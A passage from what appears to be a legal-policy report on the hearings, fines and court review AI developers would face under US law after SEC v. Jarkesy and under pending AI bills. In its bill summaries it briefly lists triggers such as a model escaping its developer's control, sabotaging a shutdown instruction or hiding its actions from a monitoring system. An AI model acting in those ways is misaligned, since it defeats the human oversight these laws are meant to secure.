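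Reactor hearings can also draw on decades of operating experience and detailed safety standards, and an applicant can save time by using a design the NRC has already approved. The NRC prefers written testimony because it is more precise on complex technical subjects, which makes sense when experts mostly agree on what to measure. AI regulators have much less experience and fewer standards to draw on. A test for dangerous abilities may be new and its meaning disputed, so questioning the test's designers in person could be worth the time.

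Outsiders' right to take part is a bigger difference. In most licensing hearings the NRC's staff act as a neutral party between an applicant and its opponents, so simpler procedure mainly takes tools away from the opponents. If an AI statute offered a hearing only to the developer, there would be no opponents for simpler procedure to restrict, and the developer might well lobby for more procedure. A statute that admitted outsiders would have to say which ones. Somebody who lives near a reactor has an obvious interest in its safety, but a model on the internet might affect anyone. NRC boards could once admit people without such an interest at their discretion, but they had done so only twice since 2004. One of those cases was the enforcement action against Andrew Siemaszko, a former reactor engineer, and the commissioners overruled the board.

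The NRC has found ways to hold hearings on secret material. In March 2026 it announced the chance to contest a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky. *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026) includes a procedure for giving possible opponents access to sensitive information so that they can prepare their objections. After the September 11 attacks, an NRC board extended a deadline because security information was unavailable. An AI regulator could use these methods for evidence about biological weapons or the security of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It would need them more often than the NRC does, because much of the evidence against a developer could be dangerous to publish.

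In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of possible AI restrictions, Mark and Scher (2025) offer the NRC, along with the aviation and drug regulators, as a model for approving AI releases. Reactor builders need permission to build and then to operate, and must include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that the AI equivalents would be isolating a model from outside networks and preventing its theft or escape. They also use the Atomic Energy Act, which keeps sensitive nuclear research secret, as a precedent for classifying AI research. The two ideas conflict at a hearing, because the more research the government classifies, the less an outside opponent can see or answer.

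Mark and Scher think an approval system would contain enough procedure to protect developers, but they worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI, especially in rulemaking. The NRC's record partly supports that worry. The agency took almost three years, from April 2001 to January 2004, to adopt its first simplified reactor hearings, but only eight months to adopt the 2026 rule, with the President and Congress pressing for speed. Even the agency's fastest hearings will take about five months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model in question.

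## Which AI penalties would have to go to court after SEC v. Jarkesy?

Since 2024, some agencies have lost the power to hear disputes over certain fines themselves, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still does so. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court ruled that a man accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could fine him, and agencies don't have juries. An AI regulator would probably have to go to court to fine a developer for lying about safety. It could probably refuse a licence without going to court, and in most of the country it could also order a model out of use that way.

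### The jury right and its exception

The Seventh Amendment, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars. At the time, English courts of law used juries and usually awarded money, while courts of equity had no juries and mostly ordered people to do something or to stop. The amendment covers claims like those heard in the courts of law, including new ones that Congress creates. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), for example, the government sued a property developer for fines under the Clean Water Act, and the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury.

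Disputes over "public rights" are an exception, and Congress can let an agency decide them without a jury. The exception goes back to an 1856 case about a customs collector who had not handed over public money. The government audited his account, then seized and sold his land without going to court, and the Supreme Court upheld the sale. The Court later extended the exception to immigration, relations with Indian tribes, public lands, and benefits such as pensions and patents. Congress and the President could historically have settled all these matters without judges, but the Court admits that it has never fully explained where public rights end.

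In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court applied the exception to workplace safety. A 1970 law let the Labor Department set safety standards and let a separate commission fine employers who broke them. Two employers whose workers had died argued that a jury should decide their fines. The Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had created a claim "unknown to the common law". Agencies already had many such powers, and by 1986 over 200 statutes let them impose fines themselves, a practice that the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) had recommended.

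### The case against George Jarkesy

Between 2007 and 2010 Jarkesy, an investment adviser, raised about $24 million from 120 investors for two funds. The SEC accused him and his firm of lying about the funds' strategy, auditor and broker, and of inflating the funds' value to collect higher fees. Until 2010 the SEC would have had to sue in federal court to fine someone like him. That year the Dodd-Frank Act let it choose between a court and its own hearings, and in 2013 it chose a hearing. An administrative law judge (ALJ) ruled against Jarkesy in 2014. The commissioners issued the final order in 2020, which fined him and his firm $300,000, made the firm give up $685,000 in profits, and barred him from the industry.

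Writing for a 6–3 Supreme Court majority in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts first asked whether the case resembled one that a court of law would have heard. The fine almost settled the question because it was meant to punish and deter. Under the securities statutes, the SEC had to consider how blameworthy the person was and whether they had broken the law before, and it did not have to give any of the money to victims. The charge also closely resembled fraud, which juries had been trying since before the Constitution.

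Roberts then concluded that the public rights exception did not apply. The SEC was policing dealings between private people in an existing market, so its case was "a common law suit in all but name". He distinguished *Atlas Roofing* by comparing the workplace standards in that case to a building code. Those standards let an employer dig a trench with vertical walls in solid rock, for example, but required a slope of 26 degrees in loose sand, and no English court had ever heard a claim about such rules.

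Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that a fine for breaking a federal statute always involves a public right, because the government is enforcing a duty owed to the public. She said the Court had upheld every such scheme it had considered. She also pointed out that workplace safety law overlaps with old claims for negligence and wrongful death about as much as securities law overlaps with fraud. And she argued that if a punitive fine is nearly enough to require a jury, *Atlas Roofing* must be wrong, since the employers in that case faced punitive fines too. The majority did not fully answer this last point, saying only that it need not decide whether later cases had already overruled *Atlas Roofing*.

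The Court also left open how to recognise a public right outside the familiar categories, and whether agencies may still issue orders that don't involve money. It did not rule on Jarkesy's objection to the administrative law judges' protection from removal.

### Trench rules, vapes and old wine

Agencies won most of the early challenges. Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling* (2025) counted 38 rulings on *Jarkesy* arguments, and challengers had lost 34 of them. The count weights minor and major rulings equally, and some of the challengers' later wins have been important. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes the main appeals. Courts generally agree that a fine implicates the Seventh Amendment, so the dispute has mostly been over the public rights exception.

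One approach is to ask whether Congress merely relabelled an old common law claim. The Third Circuit appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose a fine under its rules for flying hazardous goods such as flammable paint, because those rules were detailed technical instructions. The Fourth Circuit did the same for nursing home standards, adding that the government could fine a home even if no resident had been harmed, whereas a common law claim required harm. But the Third Circuit ruled against the Labor Department when it fined a farm for not giving foreign workers the housing and kitchen access in their job order, because that resembled a claim for breach of contract. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the farm case, *Sun Valley Orchard*, and may use it to clarify the test.

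The Fifth and Seventh Circuits look instead at history. Both let bank regulators fine individual bankers without going to court. But in *Texas Tobacco Barn*, the Fifth Circuit held that the Department of Health and Human Services could not use its own hearings to fine a shop for selling flavoured vapes that lacked federal authorisation. The judges compared the charge to old lawsuits against people who sold "bad provisions or wine". They rejected the government's argument that Congress had created a new and comprehensive system for tobacco products, although a similar argument had succeeded in *Atlas Roofing*.

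The Fifth Circuit went further in March 2026. After a hearing before an ALJ, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had barred the software company Intuit for twenty years from advertising its products as free. The FTC had imposed no fine, so Intuit had no right to a jury. The court still ruled that a federal judge had to hear the case, because the charge of deceptive advertising resembled traditional claims of fraud and deceit. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

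### Fines that nobody has to pay

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four phone companies in 2024 for failing to protect their customers' location data. AT&T's fine was about $57 million and Verizon's about $47 million. The FCC could have held a formal hearing before an ALJ, but in practice it never does. It sends a notice of the charge, reads the company's written reply, and issues an order. If the company doesn't pay, the Justice Department may sue within five years, and a jury then hears the case afresh.

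AT&T and Verizon paid their FCC penalties, appealed, and argued that they should have had a jury first. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T, while the appeals court in New York rejected Verizon's claim. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, eight to one. Roberts wrote that the orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest, or hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take the money out of Jarkesy's wages. A jury is required before the final decision on the facts, but not before every preliminary step.

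Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that rule for the future but dissented because the companies had not known about it. The FCC had ordered them to pay within thirty days and insisted that no jury was necessary. When they paid, no phone company had ever had a jury trial in a suit to collect such a fine.

So companies had a right to a jury but in practice never used it. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says more of them may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. An AI developer might hesitate to do so, though, if it needed the same regulator's approval for its next model. Roberts noted that the FCC may consider the facts behind an unpaid fine in a later proceeding, as long as the company can dispute them again. If an AI statute worked the same way, a developer that refused to pay could have to answer the same accusation, without a jury, when it next applied for a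 licence.

The decision may also help other agencies, since at least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures. But it offers less support to a statute that collects the money first and provides a jury afterwards, because Roberts relied on the fact that the phone companies owed nothing until a jury ruled. A district court in Pennsylvania had already accepted a later jury trial for certain tax penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *Post-Jarkesy Litigation Over the Scope of the Jury Trial Right* (2025).

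### What the SEC and other agencies did

The SEC now takes to federal court the kind of cases it used to hear itself, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ended its pending in-house proceedings in September 2024. The SEC also dropped charges against at least eight auditors, in cases it can bring only in its own hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Drops Auditor Misconduct Cases After In-House Judges Ruling* (2024). One of two contested cases it dismissed in August 2024 did not even seek a fine, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Dismisses In-House Proceedings Against Accountants Following Jarkesy* (2024). The accountants in both contested cases had sued the SEC, so it may have wanted to avoid a ruling against it.

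Few cases now reach the SEC's judges, as the table shows. The older figures come from the National Law Review and the recent ones from the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026).

| Six months | New cases before ALJs | New cases before the commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2013 | 121 | Not given |
| April to September 2014 | 139 | Not given |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 4 | 61 |
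| April to September 2025 | 0 | 25 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 | 7 |

*Jarkesy* can't explain the whole decline. During the table's ten-year gap, *Lucia v. SEC* cast doubt on the appointment of the SEC's judges. All the recent figures postdate *Jarkesy*, yet the number of cases before the commissioners still fell from 61 to 7. Enforcement as a whole has also shrunk. Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift in Priorities* (2026) reports 456 actions in fiscal year 2025, the fewest in at least twenty years.

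Most agency hearings don't involve fines. In *Beyond Jarkesy*, Yeatman (2026) estimates that even a very broad reading of the decision would have moved only 1.5% of agency cases to court in the 2022 fiscal year. Yeatman published the survey with the Pacific Legal Foundation, which favours moving such cases to court and has an interest in showing that the courts could cope. The estimate is still believable because benefit claims and immigration cases make up so much of the total. But it is a poor guide to the share of a new AI regulator's cases that would go to court, since its caseload might consist mainly of penalties.

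### Sorting the sanctions

| Sanction | Who would probably decide | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a false safety report | A jury | The developer made the false statement to a regulator, not to a customer |
| Fine for unlicensed deployment | The agency if the rules are technical, a jury in the Fifth Circuit | *Sun Valley* is pending |
| Refusal of a licence | The agency | Little |
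| Withdrawal of a licence | The agency | The developer may claim a private right to sell its own model |
| Order to suspend a model | The agency in most places, a federal judge in the Fifth Circuit if the rule is broad | Other courts may follow the Intuit ruling |
| Negotiated settlement | Nobody, because the parties agree | None about the jury, since a party can waive it |

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave testers no useful help with biological weapons, although its own engineers had recorded the opposite. A fine for this would punish a false statement about an important fact, just as the SEC's fine did. The regulator could argue that the duty to report is new and that no investor or customer was party to the report. That argument would be weaker if the developer also published the report and customers relied on it. A fine for filing late, or for leaving out a required test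 result, is more like the trench rules and could probably stay with the agency.

The fine for unlicensed deployment is harder to classify. Under the Third and Fourth Circuits' approach, a licence requirement for AI models looks new, and a developer could breach it without hurting anyone. The Fifth Circuit would probably treat the developer like any other seller of unauthorised products. None of the rulings on fines described above comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many AI companies are based.

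The wording of the duty might matter as much as which court hears the case. A rule against releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" resembles negligence law, so it would give developers a better argument for a jury in any court than a rule requiring a model to pass specified tests before release, which resembles a building code. An AI regulator would start with few agreed technical standards, so Congress may well begin with the broad wording. It could reduce the risk that fines would require a jury by tying them to a narrower breach, such as switching off a required filter.

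Licensing decisions are less likely to have to go to court. A developer asking for permission it has never had is much like someone applying for a patent. Withdrawing a licence takes away something the developer already has, but the law still treats that differently from a fine. Corso (2026), in *SEC Defeats Post-Jarkesy Challenge To Industry Bans*, reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Washington held that the SEC could still use its own hearings to bar people from the securities industry. That trial court ruling doesn't bind other courts.

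A developer ordered to suspend a model would have no right to a jury, because orders to stop doing something traditionally came from equity courts, which sat without juries. The developer might still have a right to a federal judge under the Intuit decision. Intuit is a California company, but the FTC Act lets a company appeal wherever it does business, and Intuit chose the Fifth Circuit. If an AI statute contained the same provision, California developers that do business there could also appeal to the Fifth Circuit. The regulator's best protection would again be a precise rule, because the Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC's broad ban on deceptive practices with the detailed workplace standards in *Atlas Roofing*.

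### Does *Jarkesy* stop the drift?

For some fines, *Jarkesy* clearly improves the developer's position. A federal trial has a judge with life tenure, strict rules of evidence and a jury, none of which the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) provides. But the hearing that the trial replaced was a formal one, before an administrative law judge. Immigration courts, veterans' appeals and patent disputes are the big programmes that use Type B hearings, which fall outside the APA's hearing provisions. They deal with matters that the Supreme Court lists as public rights, which agencies can still decide without a jury. So the decision has made formal agency hearings rarer and left most Type B hearings unchanged.

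The FCC case also gives Congress an approved model for letting an AI regulator impose fines, in which the agency reads some documents and issues an order without an evidentiary hearing. The developer gets a jury only if it refuses to pay and the Justice Department sues. If most developers pay, nearly all fines will in effect be Type C decisions. The Justice Department could also decline to sue over a violation that the regulator considered serious, unless Congress let the regulator bring its own lawsuits.

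A regulator might also use licence conditions, refusals and suspensions instead of fines. These can cost a developer far more than a fine, but the jury right doesn't cover them, even when a developer loses a model worth billions, though it does cover a penalty as small as $21. The regulator can also impose them with very little procedure in some cases, because the APA's protections are weaker for first licences and wilful breaches.

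So far there is more evidence that agencies have an incentive to do this than that they are doing it. The SEC has kept its industry bans in-house, which fits the theory. But it dropped the auditors' cases, in which a suspension was the main threat, and it brought fewer cases overall. An agency that licenses products would be a better test than the SEC, which doesn't, but none of the appeals above concerned an agency that had switched from fines to licence refusals.

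Congress could let a developer facing a fine choose between the agency's hearing and a federal court, an option that the Congressional Research Service considers likely to satisfy the Seventh Amendment. Some developers would choose the agency because it is cheaper and quicker, or because they would rather not explain their model's failures to a jury in public. The Constitution usually doesn't require a court for licence withdrawals and suspensions, so a developer's best hope of a formal hearing in those cases is still the phrase "on the record" in the statute.

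## What hearings would the AI bills in Congress give a developer?

In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government shut down an AI model. Neither bill's hearing provisions include the phrase "on the record." The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the developer a quick hearing before an officer whom the Secretary of Commerce may choose, and would leave fines to the courts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would provide a hearing before a fine but not over a shutdown. A 2024 Senate bill provided no hearing for a fine or a shutdown. Under any of the three, an agency could probably act against a developer informally from its first case.

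### The power to suspend a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, describes it as the core of that draft after seven weeks of revision. Most of the bill covers what developers must publish, report and have auditors check, but Section 8 also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, the model's release to others, or its use inside the company.

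The power covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To use it, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

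The developer in the earlier example called its unfiltered version a test copy for a few partners. The bill's definitions would help it, because "deploy" does not include sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. The parties would then argue about what the partners were doing with the model. But the definition would not help against an emergency order, because section 8 also covers development and internal use.

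### Up to 45 days before a court can step in

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order requires only a "preliminary determination" that the danger exists, and the Secretary doesn't have to prepare a technical assessment first. Normally the developer first gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.

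The table assumes that the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and that the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's decision after the hearing is due |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
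| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court must have set a schedule by now |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. In the table, seven days after the decision would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day is entitled to a decision by day 30, so the order ends by day 37. Asking at once therefore shortens the order by at most eight days, unless the Secretary decides sooner.

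Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review the provisional one or put it on hold. So a model could be off the market for 45 days before any judge considered whether it was dangerous, which is a serious loss for a company whose model has a useful life of a few months. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the bill doesn't let a judge consider the question at all.

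During those 45 days, the Attorney General may sue to enforce a provisional order, and the court must grant an injunction against anyone who has violated it or is about to. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, so one that lasted all 45 days could cost $450 million. Wilful violations are also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The exception is for constitutional claims: a developer may go to court at any time to argue that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The wording doesn't clearly cover a complaint that the Secretary treated this particular developer unfairly. All other suits over an emergency order must go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit, but the exception preserves the power of any federal court to hear constitutional claims. A developer that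 does business in Texas might therefore sue there, within the Fifth Circuit, which sided with Intuit against the FTC.

Section 8 gives a developer another argument, though a weak one. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. The bill makes any such restriction unenforceable if it doesn't follow that section, and lets the developer sue. A developer that received neither notice nor a written explanation for the lack of notice might argue that the order against it broke section 8's rules. But the ban on early review of provisional orders makes an exception only for constitutional claims.

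### What happens if the Secretary is late

The developer's best protection in the timetable is that delay counts against the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and, once the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the application. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the suspension ends, and the Secretary may not impose another on the same facts. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the decision is due only five days before the suspension ends.

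A developer can sometimes get an order lifted faster by applying for its withdrawal than by seeking a hearing. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The developer can apply on that basis, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A company that can simply switch its filter back on would do better to apply. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject any later application that presents no new facts.

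### A hearing with few rules

The hearing does give the developer two useful guarantees. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, which is more than the pension insurer had to give LTV in 1990. The Secretary must also show that "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define, supports the order.

Most of the APA's other formal-hearing protections are missing. The developer has no stated right to call witnesses or question the government's. The Secretary may use information that never came up at the hearing, and the staff who investigated the model may advise on the outcome. There is no ban on private conversations about the case. Even the EPA's informal hearings on clean-up orders, which the D.C. Circuit approved in 1989, required the presiding lawyer to have had no earlier role in the case.

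The hearing officer may not have much power either. Under the bill, the hearing "may be conducted by a hearing officer designated by the Secretary", but the Secretary makes the final determination, and so would decide whether their own order was justified. Agency heads make the final decision in formal cases too, but only after an administrative law judge (ALJ) has written a decision, whereas Section 8 doesn't require the hearing officer to write anything.

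Could a court still hold that this has to be a formal hearing? The developer could point to the word "hearing", and could add that the APA accepts specially designated officers in place of ALJs. The evidence on the other side is stronger:

- The drafters cited the APA when they wanted its procedures. Section 3 of the bill requires the department to make its rules under section 553 of the APA, and section 8 refers to the APA's provision on which agency actions a court can review. The hearing provision has no such reference.
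- The court may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The usual test after a formal hearing is substantial evidence.
- The Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, which would leave little time for a trial-type procedure.

A court would probably treat this as a Type B hearing with few procedural protections, because section 8 requires neither a neutral decision-maker nor a closed record. Due process might require some of the missing protections.

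The order of events could matter more than the rules. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the Secretary must complete a technical assessment using them before issuing a final order, but need not do so before issuing a provisional one. The hearing concerns the provisional order, so the Secretary could hold it, reject the developer's arguments, finish the assessment in the following days, and issue a final order based on that assessment. The developer would never have had a hearing on the most important document in the case. NRC boards used to wait for the staff's analysis before holding a hearing, which was slow but let the parties contest the analysis.

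The developer gets no new hearing when the Secretary issues the final order, or at any later renewal. The order can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a fresh finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge it in court. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it states otherwise, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so it could already apply to a replacement.

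Only the developer may ask for a hearing, although the order also binds its affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helps it continue the banned activity. A hospital or software firm that had built its product on the model would have no right to be heard, and neither would someone who objected that the Secretary had not suspended a model. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, opens reactor hearings to anyone whose interest a licence may affect.

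### Experts for the auditors

Section 8 doesn't require the hearing officer to have any legal or technical qualifications. The Secretary could choose an ALJ, perhaps one on loan from another agency, or a machine learning researcher, or a political aide. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding but may ignore the advice. The bill's definition of that post doesn't mention expertise.

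The FRONTIER Act does require expertise elsewhere. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, the auditor would have to describe its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and panels of experts would advise the Under Secretary on granting or withdrawing licences. A developer that might lose its model has no guarantee of similar expert review.

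A private audit can also lead to a case before the department. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, an auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer would then probably want to question the auditor's staff, who work for a private company outside the department. Without a right to call or cross-examine them, the developer would have to answer their written conclusions.

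A lack of money may make it hard to find a suitable officer. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill authorises no funding or special hiring power for the new Under Secretary's office. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the office pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Without those provisions, the department would probably choose the officer from its existing staff.

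### Fines under the FRONTIER Act

A developer that breaks the bill's rules on publishing, reporting or auditing could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in would enforce those rules. The Attorney General would also sue for the larger fines for disobeying an emergency order. Because the Secretary of Commerce would not impose fines, the bill avoids most of the trouble that *Jarkesy* has caused for agencies that impose fines themselves.

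For many deployment violations, the developer would go before a federal judge and probably a jury, with no agency hearing first. The protection is weaker when the developer is accused of disobeying an emergency order, because the court cannot re-examine whether a final order was valid. The jury would decide only whether the developer had disobeyed it. To challenge the order, the developer has to bring its own case, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

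Under the bill, the courts punish developers, but the Secretary decides whether to stop a model. That decision could cost the company far more than the punishment, and it has the fewest procedural rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model to be able to shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and cases where the model hides its actions from a monitoring system. The Secretary could not issue an order over a danger that has not yet produced an incident, so the developer that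 switched off its own filter would probably be outside the bill's reach until one occurred.

The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The department's process ends within about a week and includes no hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the suspension ends if the Secretary fails to decide.

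In return, the company can reach a court much sooner. It may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to ask for reconsideration first.

It is hard to say which bill treats a developer better. Being able to go to an appeals court on the first day would help a company a lot if its model is offline. But appeals judges don't hear witnesses, and they would be reviewing a file that no hearing had tested. The order also has no expiry date, while under the other bill the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify a suspension again every 90 days.

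The AI Kill Switch Act does provide a hearing for fines. The Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order, after "reasonable notice and opportunity for a hearing". This wording is close to the loosest of the three compared earlier, so the company would probably get a Type B hearing unless it won the right to a formal one in court. The bill sets no qualifications for the person who presides.

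The company would also have a good argument for a jury. The Secretary must consider how culpable it was and whether it had broken the law before, and in *Jarkesy* the Supreme Court treated both factors as signs that a penalty is meant to punish. If the courts struck down the agency's own fines, the bill would still let the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in court.

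### A ban followed by a "rereview"

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to check powerful models before release. The developer would run a test designed by the office, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and send in the results. The Under Secretary heading the office would have up to 90 days to review them and could ban the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough.

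A developer facing a ban would receive an explanation and, if the Under Secretary thought it appropriate, technical feedback. It could then submit more material and ask for a "rereview", which the same Under Secretary would have to finish within another 90 days. It could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to review the ban, again within 90 days, and the bill would let the Secretary confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". If the developer used every step in turn, the process could take about 280 days, including the time allowed for sending out results.

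The bill provided no hearing at any stage, so a ban would have been a Type C decision. There is a case for this, because the dispute would mostly be about test results and safeguards, and written technical exchanges may settle such questions better than cross-examination would. The APA exempts decisions that rest solely on tests from its formal hearing requirements. The bill also had the strongest expertise requirements of the congressional bills described here. The office's staff had to include specialists in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and the Under Secretary needed national security experience and the Senate's approval. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules, which would have helped it compete for specialists but also made them easier to dismiss.

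The lack of a hearing is much harder to defend for fines. Section 9 of the Senate bill required the Under Secretary to fine anyone who broke the Act or its regulations up to $1 million a day, without mentioning notice or a hearing. The Constitution would have required some procedure before a company had to pay, so the office would have had to create one. Under *Jarkesy*, decided six months before the bill, a company could also have demanded a jury. The Attorney General could bring enforcement suits, but the bill did not require the Under Secretary to use them.

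The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets out no hearing. Developers of advanced models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before they could release a model, and the fine for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day. A minimum fine that high would make a fair procedure more important, because the official imposing it could not choose a smaller fine when the violation was doubtful.

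### Randomly chosen "AI Judges"

The most court-like procedure was in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill written outside Congress for members to adopt or adapt. It would have created a new agency and required separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment of any "high-concern" system.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024). The agency's head would appoint people as AI Judges. Three of them, drawn at random, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, reject it, set conditions or ask for changes. A developer that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could choose to reconsider the whole case, and then to a court.

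Random selection prevents both the agency's leaders and the developer from picking a friendly panel. Rotating cases among ALJs serves a similar purpose. The evaluators would have no vote, but they would supply technical knowledge that the judges lacked, much as scientists do on the NRC's boards. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* preferred to have technical people decide, with judges stepping in only to keep the process fair.

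Mowshowitz supports much of the bill but objects that its appeals give a company several attempts at approval. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because people most want to avoid punishing the innocent. With a dangerous AI model, he argues, the priority should be never to let a company train or release one by mistake. He would prefer easier requirements and fewer attempts. He also worries about resubmissions, presumably because a company that drew a strict panel could apply again and hope for a more lenient one.

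The objection is a good one for permits, because a company's appeal can correct only a wrongful refusal. But the bill seems to have partly addressed it. Jules Robins, also quoted by Mowshowitz, praised the bill for giving a second official in the agency legal standing to contest its head's decisions when the head wasn't cautious enough. The objection applies less well to fines, which punish past conduct and so bring back the ordinary worry about innocent defendants. For emergencies, the FRONTIER Act deals with the problem by making the suspension take effect before the hearing. The developer may have several chances to reverse the suspension, but the model stays off the market in the meantime.

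Another weakness of the model bill for developers was that the judges were to score each application on a list of factors that included the company's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz reads this to mean that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. If that is right, a refusal might not take away anything the due process clause protects, and the developer's only right to a panel would come from the statute.

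The center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025, which covers only developers that spend at least $1 billion on training. Independent private auditors would certify a model's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before it issued a permit, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). The center mentions auditors in its announcement but not AI Judges. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors, so the recent proposals depend more on experts who examine the model and less on officials who hear the dispute.

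### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology legislation, lists it as under deliberation. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced the same day, according to the official record. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when the next one meets in January 2027 will expire, including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Romney's bill expired that way within weeks of its introduction, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills, and could rewrite the hearing provisions when they do.

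| Proposal and decision | Who decides | Hearing | Expertise required | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, suspension | Secretary of Commerce | Expedited hearing after the order, with a decision in 30 days | None for the hearing officer | District court in Washington once there is a final order, then the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act, fine | A federal court | A trial, probably with a jury | None | An appeals court |
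| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | None, only a request to reconsider | None | D.C. Circuit |
| AI Kill Switch Act, fine | Secretary of Homeland Security | "Opportunity for a hearing" | None | No court named, so the APA's general rules apply |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, fine | Not specified | None set out | None for the decider | Not specified |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, ban | Under Secretary | None, only a rereview | National security experience for the Under Secretary, technical specialists on the staff | Secretary of Commerce, then a court under the APA's general rules |
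| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, fine | Under Secretary | None | As for a ban | No court named, so the APA's general rules apply |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, permit | Three AI Judges drawn at random | Panel review within 60 days | Private technical evaluators help the panel | Appeal board, then the courts |

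## What procedure do AI developers get from governments today?

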